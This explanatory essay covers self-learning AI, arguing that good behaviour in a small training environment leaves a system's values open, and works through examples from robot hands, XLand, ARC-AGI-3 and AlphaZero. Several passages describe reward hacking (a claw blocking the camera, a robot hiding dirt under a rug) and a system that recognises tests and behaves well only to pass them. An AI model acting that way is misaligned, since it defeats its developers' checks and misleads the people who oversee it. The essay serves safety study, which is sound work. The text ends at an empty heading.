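# Self-learning AI: training in a small environment, acting in the whole world

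## The argument and its terms

Self-learning AI is artificial intelligence that gains lasting knowledge or skill without new lessons from its developers. Some authors call this autonomous learning. People routinely learn this way. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them anything new to read. A machine that could do the same in any subject would be well on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and do most of the intellectual work people can.

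Developers could train a self-learning AI in a small, cheap environment, check that it behaves well there, and let it learn the rest after release. AI safety researchers have argued for years about how much that check is worth. It does not cover situations that were absent from training, and a system that keeps learning will meet such situations, including some it creates itself.

### Training, reward and deployment

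Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program does well on some measure its developers have chosen. In reinforcement learning, that measure is a number called the reward. Each attempt at a task gets a reward, and the training procedure changes the weights so that whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely next time. Alan Turing described teaching machines in these terms in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and added that his definitions of reward and punishment "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". His caution is still useful, because the fact that reward changes a system does not settle whether the system comes to want reward or anything else.

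Each attempt at a task is an episode. The training environment is everything the developers use to shape the system, including tasks, data, simulated worlds and feedback. Deployment begins when people put the system to use, and the deployment world is everything it can then meet or affect. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) treat training and deployment as separate phases, with no further training after release, and state that they do so for simplicity. Continual learning makes this distinction less clear because the system keeps changing during deployment, through its weights, memory, tools or the software around it.

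A training distribution is the set of situations that occur in training and how often each one occurs. Distribution shift happens when deployment brings different situations, or the same ones in different proportions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter that learns to answer questions from reports in which the temperature averages 10°C. The same program then starts to receive reports from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C.

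*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) retells a famous cautionary tale about this. US Army researchers train a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passes a test on photographs it has never seen, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it, because the researchers' tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found an original source, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on the website gwern.net, concludes that it probably never happened. The statistical point holds even if the story is false, and *Context disaster*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates it with barrels. Random draws from one barrel support guarantees about further draws from that barrel but not about draws from a different one, though they may still be informative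 if the two barrels are alike.

A system can fail in a new situation by becoming incompetent. A more worrying failure is goal misgeneralization, in which the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In reward hacking, the fault lies instead in the reward, which the system earns in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people rewarded for grasping a ball, judging its success through a camera. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

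"Human-compatible values" are harder to define. Roughly, they are aims that people could accept a powerful system acting on, but some authors mean obedience, others harmlessness, and others moral ends that the system would share with people. The position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025) lists obedience, honesty, transparency and prosociality among the attributes people would expect of a submissive agent, and points out that none of them would make the agent good at solving hard problems. This distinction between what a system can do and what it aims for recurs throughout the argument.

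### The six premises

In its plainest form the argument goes like this:

1. A self-learning system acquires, in deployment, knowledge and skills that nobody taught it.
2. Its developers therefore need to train only the ability to learn, and a small environment can suffice for that.
3. Small environments are cheaper, faster and safer than the real world, so developers will use them.
4. Deployment then contains situations that were absent from training, and the system's own learning adds more.
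5. Failed predictions correct wrong beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects wrong values.
6. So good behaviour in training leaves the system's values open.

These ideas date from different times and have no obvious single originator. Turing had the second in 1950, and Yudkowsky had the statistical core of the fourth and sixth by 2008. In 2022 several people stated most of the chain at once. One of them, Nate Soares, predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that AI systems would at some point start to work well in domains far beyond their training, but that their alignment (the match between their goals and the ones people intended) would not carry over. One of the clearest recent versions is *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, whose author claims no originality.

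According to Byrnes, a machine could keep learning on its own if it could generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and accumulate them, building new ideas on earlier ones. Selection is the hard part. The rules of chess determine who won, and a proof checker can confirm each step in formal mathematics, but running a business and moral philosophy have no comparable test. There, people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent, which improves with practice. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available AI models did not have all three abilities. A person who notices a mistake can discard it permanently, whereas a model of that time could build on a correction only within the text it was working on. The first premise was therefore partly a forecast when Byrnes wrote. He believed it because an AI could not work as a chief executive without continuing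 to figure out new things in new domains.

The second premise is older than the field. Turing estimated that writing an adult mind by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years, so he proposed programming a child's mind and educating it instead. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program could be short. This would reduce the programming but not the teaching, which he expected to take about as much work as educating a human child. The modern premise is bolder because it also assumes that a small training environment is enough.

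There are reasons to think the training environment can be made smaller. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a short statement of the pessimistic case, defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics although no ancestor was ever selected for it. The Goodfire essay points out that an environment can teach skill even when its designers have badly misunderstood it. This is because almost any structured environment rewards being smarter. If a team meant to train a model on weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would be poor at predicting the weather, but it would still know more than it did before.

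The premise is only that a small environment "can suffice", and there is evidence that small environments give unreliable results. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes simulations in which populations of artificial agents evolved to find food and water. The size of the world mattered as much as the quality of the agents' sensors. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or the spread of harmful mutations. Evolution in a simulated population is a cruder process than training a neural network, and developers can rerun a failed experiment, so these results hardly refute the premise. But they do suggest that finding a small environment that works may take many tries.

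The third premise is that developers will want those tries to be safe and inexpensive. *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports this premise on grounds of safety and cost. Nobody can train a dangerous system by letting it act, seeing whether it kills the operators, and penalizing it if it does. Nor can anyone afford to fail a million times at a huge project in the real world, though a million failures in a simulator may be affordable. This is probably the least controversial premise, although it holds somewhat less strictly for developers who continue training on live use.

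Some of the shift that follows comes from outside the system, as with the weather reporter. The rest is self-generated, meaning that it comes from the system's own new ideas, options and effects on the world. For example, an AI running a company might work out a new kind of financial contract. It would then face choices about how to sell the contract that no training episode could have covered, because the contract did not exist during training. *AGI Ruin* argues more generally that becoming more intelligent is itself a large shift, since it opens up new actions and new ways of thinking. Better simulators help with shift from outside, but much less with self-generated shift, because their designers would have to anticipate discoveries that they have not made.

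None of this would matter much if models corrected flawed values the way they correct false beliefs. The Goodfire essay uses two examples to explain why they might not. In the first, a flaw in the training data leaves a model with the habit of guessing that logarithms start with the digit 2. Later, in use, it designs something with a wrong logarithm in it. The code that depends on the number fails, or the simulated bridge behaves absurdly in a storm, and the model tracks down the error and learns to distrust the habit without any help from its trainers. In the second example, the flaw is in data meant to teach niceness, and the model ends up valuing things that seem nice, but also people's psychological dependence on it. The model might notice this second desire and get rid of it if it conflicts with something else the model wants. But it would be judging by the desires it already has, and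 no failure like the bridge's would show it that they differ from the ones its trainers intended.

Ngo and colleagues make a closely related point about systems that plan. Such a system may have one learned part that predicts what each action will lead to and another that scores the predicted outcomes. The predictions become more accurate with experience, but if the scoring is wrong, this makes things worse because the system gets better at reaching the wrong outcome.

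"Nothing comparable" is still too strong if it means nothing at all, because people do correct a system's values by giving it feedback. The premise is about the default case, when the feedback stops or the system can get good feedback by fooling people. Byrnes reports that critics such as Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope reject even this version and expect values to carry over further than skills.

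### A toy example

The last step, to open values, is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a cleaning robot learns in a simulated flat. It might learn the goal its designers intended, which is to leave no dirt on the floor, or it might learn the goal of leaving no dirt that its camera can see. On a bare floor, both goals call for the same behaviour. When there is a rug, the robot can meet the second goal but not the first by sweeping dirt under it. Suppose also that the simulator tracks every speck, so sweeping dirt under a rug earns a low reward.

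Let p be the fraction of training episodes in which there is a rug, and let rugs turn up independently from one episode to the next. The chance that a single episode has no rug is 1 − p. The chance that N episodes in a row have none is (1 − p)^N. So the chance that training contains at least one episode that tells the two goals apart is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance of at least one informative episode is about 63%, so more than a third of such training runs would finish without one. Reaching about 95% takes 3,000 episodes, or roughly 3/p in general. If p = 0, as when every training floor is bare, the chance is zero however large N is and however well the system performs.

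The formula understates the developers' problem in that a single informative episode gives training only a chance to correct the wrong goal, and correcting it may take many. It also overstates the problem, because developers don't have to wait for rugs to turn up at random. They can put one in every room, and good testers do the equivalent, but this raises p only for the disagreements somebody has thought of.

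Even in a flat full of rugs, p can be zero, because it counts only the episodes in which the two goals would earn different rewards. If a person sets the reward by watching the robot's own camera feed, dirt under the rug earns full reward, and the episodes with rugs no longer distinguish the two goals. A blind spot in the judge therefore does the same damage as a gap in the environment, as with the claw in front of the camera.

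Friedl and colleagues prove a related formal result about whether developers can train an AI to report honestly what it believes, including beliefs about things the developers cannot observe. A system could do well in training by reporting its beliefs, or by predicting what the evaluators would mark as true and saying that. The two approaches give identical answers as long as the evaluators are right about everything they ask in training, but different answers later, on questions where the evaluators would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour can guarantee the honest system, even when every piece of feedback is correct. The result does not establish how likely such a method is to produce the honest system, and it does not cover methods that look inside the system.

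When two goals fit the training equally well, the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalizations to others, determines which one it learns. Yudkowsky shows how much depends on this bias by counting the possible concepts for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts all of these into "yes" and "no", so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. No feasible set of examples can narrow these down to one without an inductive bias. He gives the example of a machine that has learned "smile" from photographs of faces and later encounters microscopic sculptures of smiling faces. The photographs are consistent both with counting the sculptures as smiles and with leaving them out. People feel strongly that one answer is right, but the feeling comes from what they want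 the concept for, which the photographs do not contain.

Now move the robot into real homes. Let q be the share of deployment situations that never occur in training. The overall failure rate is

(1 − q) × (failure rate in familiar situations) + q × (failure rate in new ones).

At best, a perfect training record brings the first term to zero. It doesn't limit the second, where the failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so even then the total can be anywhere from 0 to q. If 2% of the robot's real working situations involve a rug and its training had none, its perfect record is compatible with failure in 2% of its work or in none of it.

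Self-learning makes q change over time, even if the robot's surroundings stay the same, because the robot's learning changes its own distribution. Suppose the robot discovers, some months after delivery, that it can drop a cloth over a stain. Any room could now present the same situation as a room with a rug, so a value of q measured at release is out of date.

A small q is not always reassuring either, because q measures how common the new situations are, not how much is at stake in them. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a system is general only relative to some distribution of tasks. He proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy this generality if it moves weight onto a "cliff set", a group of tasks on which performance collapses. For everyday purposes the effect is limited, because if scores run from 0 to 1, moving a share q of the tasks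 can change the average score by at most q. The fragility affects claims with a sharp threshold, and it matters in practice where a single failure would do great harm, as it might with a system that controls a power grid but not with a robot vacuum.

The philosopher John Danaher raised what he called the safety test objection, which holds that developers can test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before they release it, and that this should ensure it is friendly. *Context disaster* quotes Yudkowsky's reply. Suppose a stranger is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show whether he is honest, because a con man would hand them over too. Likewise, a robot that understands it is being tested, and wants to pass, can choose to set p to zero. This reply adds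 the strong assumption that the robot has that understanding and motive. The rug example works without it, even for a robot with no notion of being tested.

All of this supports only the word "open" in the sixth premise. The formulas measure how much evidence a training record provides about a system's goals. They do not show that the bad goal is more likely than the good one, so someone who thinks the learner's biases favour the intended goal can accept all the arithmetic and remain optimistic.

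### Language models and the small environment

The main objection to the second premise is that the best-known AI systems were not trained in a small environment. Language models, which underlie chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. That writing records much of the world, including many situations that no simulator covers, and in it many people explain what they want and why.

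A reader gave the optimistic version of this in a comment on Byrnes's post. The reader wrote that frontier language models already understand people about as well as other people do. The reader added that developers can give the models a written specification of how to behave, far more detailed than the crude drives evolution gave humans, and can add whatever is missing with each new generation of models. Another commenter argued that goals framed in concepts carry over to new situations better than goals tied to simple sensory signals, and that language models have the needed concepts.

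The usual reply is that language models learn about the world from text but learn to act in a much narrower setting. Ngo and colleagues describe a training scheme in which reinforcement learning on computer-based tasks follows pretraining. Byrnes describes the training of models that reason at length before they answer. Their developers train them on problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and hope that the skill transfers to problems where it cannot. It did transfer to new problems in science and mathematics. Byrnes also reports hearsay that the models of early 2025 got no better at poetry, and perhaps slightly worse. The Goodfire essay, from 2026, describes training as increasingly dominated by long tasks of this kind, in which the system has a lot of freedom to do things its designers did not foresee.

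This partly answers the objection. As it stands, the second premise is wrong about language models, because their developers train much more than the ability to learn. The argument has to rest on a weaker claim, which looks true: the part of training that shapes how a system acts takes place in a small environment, even when the part that supplies its knowledge does not.

The weaker claim gives a weaker conclusion, however. In the toy example, reading about housework would change the robot's starting point but not p, because an episode on a bare floor would still fail to distinguish the two goals. A robot that has read many complaints about dirt under rugs is presumably more likely to settle on the intended goal than one that has seen only floors. Neither formula accounts for this effect, which is probably the best reason to expect language models to do better than a learner that starts with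 no prior knowledge.

It is uncertain how much of that head start survives the later training. The Goodfire author thinks that reinforcement learning tends to weaken it. A system that truly wanted what its written principles describe would sometimes pass up a chance to score higher, and training favours systems that take the chance. The feedback may also reward agreeableness more than sincerity. Broad training has another drawback, because the text that explains human values also explains how people train and test AI. An early version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, correctly answered 85% of the difficult questions that Ngo and colleagues gave it about its own design and training. A model that can answer such questions is better placed to recognise a test than the robot in the flat.

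Byrnes himself gave a different answer in the thread. He said that open-ended autonomous learning is a separate axis of progress from scale, and that the models of the day had not started along it, so their good behaviour was no evidence about what happens when a system begins to remake its own ideas and options. The reader replied that if progress is continuous, there should be some warning before behaviour gets worse. Byrnes is right that a test on systems that do not keep learning cannot settle a claim about systems that do, but this leaves his side's pessimistic prediction as untested as the optimistic one.

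## A robot hand and game agents that adapted after training in simulation

The first two premises are that a system can learn new things in deployment and that developers can prepare it to do so in a small environment. Both have been true of some machines for years, in a limited form. An early example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn a Rubik's cube.

### The robot hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a neural network entirely in simulation to control the hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the network had to learn only how to handle the cube. It could flip the cube to bring a new face to the top, or give the top face a quarter turn. It earned reward for getting closer to the next target position and for reaching it, and lost reward for dropping the cube.

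Nobody can simulate a real hand exactly, because tendons wear and the pieces of a real cube stick and flex. The team therefore trained the network on many slightly wrong simulations, and used a procedure called automatic domain randomization to set how wrong they were. The procedure starts with a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand, so the lower and upper limits of each physical quantity are equal at first. It then sets one quantity to one of its limits, draws the others at random from their ranges and measures the network's performance. If the average result is good enough, it moves that limit outwards, and if the result is poor, it moves the limit back in. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8), the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams. The network had practised for roughly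 13,000 simulated years.

The team then gave the best network ten attempts on the real hand. With sensors inside the cube reporting the angles of its faces, the network got through at least half of a difficult scramble in 60% of attempts and all of it in 20%. With cameras alone, it got through at least half in 20% of attempts and never finished. These success rates are poor by industrial standards, but the network had trained without a real cube.

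Automatic widening made a large difference on an easier task, turning a plain block to a requested position. The team trained two networks for the same length of time, one with manually chosen ranges and one with automatically widened ranges. In simulation, the first averaged 42.5 successes in a row out of a possible 50, and the second averaged 40.5. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3, so the simulated scores did not predict which network would work better there. The network that located the cube was even more fragile. When trained without randomization, it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees on simulated images and by 129 degrees on real ones.

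This training world contained only a hand and a cube, but the team varied properties such as gravity and the cube's size across ranges that included their real values. The test kept the same hand, the same kind of object and the same goals. The team also tried a few things that the simulator had never contained, putting a rubber glove on the hand, tying some of its fingers together and poking the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several moves each time, although the team didn't count them.

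### How fixed weights can learn

The network's weights did not change once it was running on the real hand. It could still learn because it had a memory, a list of numbers that it rewrote about twelve times a second. At each step it computed

(next action, new memory) = f(observation, old memory),

where the weights determine the function f. The weights stay fixed and the memory changes. Suppose the cube is unusually slippery:

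1. The memory starts blank, so the first push is one that works tolerably well across all the training worlds.
2. The cube slides further than usual, and the next observation records this.
3. The function f turns the surprise into a change in the memory.
4. The next push depends on the new memory, so it is gentler.

Nobody programmed these steps. Training favoured them because no single way of moving suits every simulated world, and the network starts each episode without information about which world it is in. A network that uses its early observations earns more reward later in the episode, so training reinforces this behaviour. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because slowly adjusting the weights in training produces a network that can adapt quickly without further changes to them.

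To check that this was happening, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube fifty times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. The researchers wiped the network's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips. The next flip was slower each time, and then the times fell as the network inferred the cube's properties again. In another version, they changed the physics and left the memory intact. This caused more failures than wiping the memory, probably because the memory still reflected the old physics.

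They also disabled a random joint partway through trials. Failures jumped and then declined, but the network never performed quite as well as it did in trials where the joint was broken from the start. Its memory may have adapted too strongly to a working hand, though the researchers also suggested that it had less experience with the broken one.

In a separate test, the researchers trained a small second network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of an episode, but more than 80% correct later.

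This is learning, but it is well short of the self-learning in the first premise. The network was identifying which member of a familiar family of worlds it was in, and it lost that knowledge when the episode ended. It could not improve how it learned or build on discoveries from earlier episodes.

### Adaptive Agent and its 25 billion tasks

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied the same principle to worlds that varied in their rules as well as their physics. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground in which a task combines a game, a landscape and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added rules for how objects combine. In one task, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules could be hidden,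 so the player had to experiment, and a wrong combination could use up an object the player needed later.

The generator could produce more than 10^40 different tasks. DeepMind drew 25 billion of them, by pairing each of 50,000 landscapes with each of 500,000 games, and used them to train a system called Adaptive Agent. The agent got up to six attempts in a row at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and its memory carried over from one attempt to the next.

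Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn anything from. The training program therefore kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the gap between how well the agent did and how well it could have done. It trained the agent on these tasks and occasionally tried a new one, which replaced the lowest-regret task in the archive if its own regret was higher. The archived tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although nobody had programmed the system to make them harder. Agents trained on tasks chosen purely at random did much worse.

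DeepMind then froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 tasks that were not in its training set. On more than 80% of them, its score rose when it had more attempts, and it kept improving up to thirteen attempts, more than it had in training. DeepMind also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both the agent and people. The agent improved about as quickly as the human players, though some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The agent's early attempts looked like experiments with different pairs of objects, and once it had found the right pair, it went straight for it.

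A pool of twenty-five billion tasks is probably the opposite of a small environment for the purposes of the second premise. The tasks were easy to produce because a program wrote them, but the agent needed the variety. When DeepMind cut the pool to 200 million tasks, agents of the same size did worse, and the larger agent's performance fell more. The program also made all the tasks from the same short list of shapes, colours and relations. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator, so in terms of Arbital's barrels, they were new draws from the barrel the agent had trained on.

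The handwritten tasks differed a little more from the training tasks. The agent failed one that people could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another. DeepMind notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The agent had learned how to learn the kinds of tasks common in XLand, but thirteen attempts were not enough for it to learn this one.

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, still gave poor generalization to unfamiliar environments as the main reason reinforcement learning struggles in the real world.

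### Worlds made by other models

If too little variety in training worlds is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to generate worlds automatically, as Clune (2019) had already argued in *AI-GAs*. He proposed building general AI by automating the design of networks, the design of learning methods and the generation of environments to learn in. He thought generating environments was the hardest of the three and the least studied. His evidence that the approach could work was biological evolution, which had produced human minds from simple beginnings, using an amount of computation he called unfathomable.

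XLand automated part of this, but people had still written its vocabulary. Genie 3, a later DeepMind model, generates whole interactive scenes. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that practised in such scenes, on tasks like finding a lollipop in a candy store. A second model, based on Google's Gemini, scored the agent's attempts, and training on these scored attempts then adjusted the agent's weights. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. Although it had practised only in urban settings, the agent also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes.

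This comes closer to the first premise than the robot hand did, because the weight changes persist after the episode. It is also a bigger change than moving from one XLand task to another, although the same generator produced both kinds of landscape. I would not call the training world small, though, because it depends on everything Genie 3 had to learn to generate a convincing street. If the scoring model labels a failure as a success, training reinforces the failure, and generating more streets will not fix that.

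### ARC-AGI-3

The most demanding test of learning within an episode is probably the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 video games that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of keys and sometimes a pointer, and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people finished.

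Scores depend on how many moves a player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 moves and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1% of the credit. A very low score can therefore mean either that a model wins slowly or that it does not win. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in September.

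Those scores come from the standard setup, which discards a model's reasoning between moves, except for the notes it chooses to write. In September, ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning preserved. The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the score at the "low" setting for reasoning effort rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. Discarding the reasoning is much like wiping the robot hand's memory. The weights were the same in both setups, so the difference came from what the model could retain of its own experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same explanation for an earlier OpenAI model's score of 7.8%. With its reasoning preserved and at its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

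As it learned, the model kept notes in a compact shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. When ARC Prize let it write code, it built a maze solver for a game with guards, then added combat rules, a model of the patrols and a script that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is strong evidence for part of the first premise. A model can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without a teacher, and faster than most people. But it keeps what it learns only as long as it keeps its notes and reasoning.

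It is weak evidence for the second premise, because language models learn from an enormous amount of text before they see a game. Developers may also have prepared them for games of this type. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate and train on huge numbers of lookalike games, and its designers believe something similar happened with their two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The scored games are private and designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful, but they share the same grid, controls and division into levels.

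The benefit of preparation can also be very narrow. One set of aids researchers wrote for a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at games either. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a November model, Inkling 2 Small, with 81.7% on the previous benchmark and 2.55% on this one.

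ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. The games are deterministic and each has a fixed goal, whereas the real world is less orderly and more open-ended.

### Why a capable agent needs a model of its world

GPT-6 Astra wrote down its picture of each game, whereas researchers had to search the robot hand's memory to find its picture of the cube. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have such a picture, whether or not anyone designed it to.

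The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see the current state in full, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Someone gives the agent goals made up of as many as n steps. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have, so δ is a limit on how far it may fall short. A world model here means an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover such an estimate, with an error of at most

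√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it cannot both achieve. Suppose we want to know how often a push opens a stiff door. One goal could be to push ten times and have the door open at most three times, and the other to have it open more than three times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we repeat this with different cut-offs, we can work out the probability from the point at which the agent switches goals. Since we can reconstruct the model from the choices alone, the agent must have had the information in some form.

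For an event with an even chance, an agent with n = 50 and δ = 0.1 must have a model accurate to within about 0.11. With n = 500, the permitted error falls to about 0.03. If P is 0.01 and n is 50, the permitted error is about 0.02, which is larger than P itself, so the theorem does not require the agent to know that the event can happen. Competence at long tasks therefore guarantees a good model of common events, though that model may leave out rare ones.

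Richens and colleagues separately prove an exception: an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action does not need a model. The theorem also does not establish how an agent uses its model, or which goals it would pursue if nobody supplied them.

The theorem implies that an agent that is good at long tasks in a factory must have accurate information about the factory. A small simulator that contains no factory cannot supply that information, so it has to come from other training data or from learning on the job. The second premise relies on learning on the job, which is consistent with the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that some learning during use will be necessary wherever people cannot model the world well enough in advance, but they add that the speed of interaction with the environment limits it. The robot hand could accumulate 13,000 years of practice because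 hundreds of machines simulated it in parallel. A single agent learning how a real factory works can gather experience only as fast as the factory runs.

The theorem's assumptions leave out some of the difficulty. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent, but a real robot can break the machine it is learning about. It also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. The robot hand could not see friction and had to infer it from how the cube moved, and the theorem does not establish what an agent must know about things it cannot see.

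The theorem also covers new goals in one unchanging environment, while the second premise requires an agent to cope with a new environment. By combining the theorem with an earlier result, Richens and colleagues show that coping with a new environment takes strictly more knowledge. Suppose a warning light and a hot engine always occur together in one factory. An agent can plan well there without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know if it moves to a factory where someone has disconnected the light. A training environment can therefore be small in many ways and still prepare an agent for a larger world, but it has to vary the things that will differ there or leave the agent able to discover them safely once it arrives.

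## Programs that improve by self-play and proof checking

An agent that learns by operating a factory has to wait for the results of its actions, and it may break something. A chess program avoids both problems because a computer can simulate chess exactly. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned entirely from simulated games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules and a network with random weights, but no human games or advice about strategy (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built on human expertise.

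### One cycle of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and produces a probability p for each legal move, along with a number v between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. At first, these outputs are noise. Training then repeats the following cycle:

1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, choosing the moves for both sides.
2. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. These favour moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes a new probability for that move, called π.
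3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.
5. The next games use the new weights.

Suppose a position allows only three moves, and the network gives a bishop move 50%, a rook move 30% and a knight move 20%. The search finds that the knight move wins a piece a little later, so it tries the bishop move 200 times, the rook move 80 times and the knight move 520 times. π is then 25%, 10% and 65%, and training moves the network's probabilities towards these values. If v was 0.1 and the player goes on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so training also raises v for positions like this one.

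The search improves on the network's first guess because it looks ahead. Training teaches the network to guess immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from this better guess. Training on the result of each finished game, z, helps correct errors that the network and the search share, such as rating a lost position as won.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips, and rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings. It then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, though each game needed its own separately trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first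 program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

### Why chess raises no question about values

Chess has roughly 10^47 possible positions, so AlphaZero must constantly have met positions that were not in its training. Its goal in those positions was still clear, because the same rules score training games and real games.

The number v is a forecast of who will win, not a value in the moral sense. A network that overrates its queen will predict wins that don't happen, and training will correct this as it would any other false belief. The network doesn't have to learn the goal of winning, because programmers wrote the scoring of finished games into the search. The fifth premise, that nothing corrects wrong values the way failed predictions correct wrong beliefs, therefore does not apply here.

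Even AlphaZero's training games differed slightly from real ones, because Silver and colleagues stopped very long games and scored them as draws. This probably made little difference, since the program usually wins from a winning position before that point. Using the program for a different purpose would matter much more. Someone using it to teach a child chess would want it to lose sometimes and to make its ideas easy to follow, and the rules of chess cover neither.

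### Generating, selecting and accumulating

AlphaZero has all three ingredients that Byrnes considers necessary for open-ended learning. It generates moves, selects among them by search and by the results of games, and accumulates what it learns in its weights.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes divides selection into judging ideas by new outside evidence and judging them by whether they fit together, which he calls discernment. Natural selection uses only outside evidence, since organisms survive or die without anybody understanding why. Mathematicians built most of their subject through discernment, long before computers could check a proof. Most research mixes the two. Byrnes compares evidence to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because somebody has to work out which measurements are worth making and what they mean.

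Byrnes is arguing here with Quintin Pope, who holds that a system can teach itself a subject only if it is better at telling its good answers from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Byrnes thinks this is partly right, but adds that the ability to judge answers can itself improve, even without a source of correct answers, as it does in people who spend years thinking about mathematics. AlphaZero shows a limited version of this. Its value estimate, v, judges a position without playing it out and improves with practice, but it does so because the results of finished games keep correcting it, a kind of correction mathematicians don't have.

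### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

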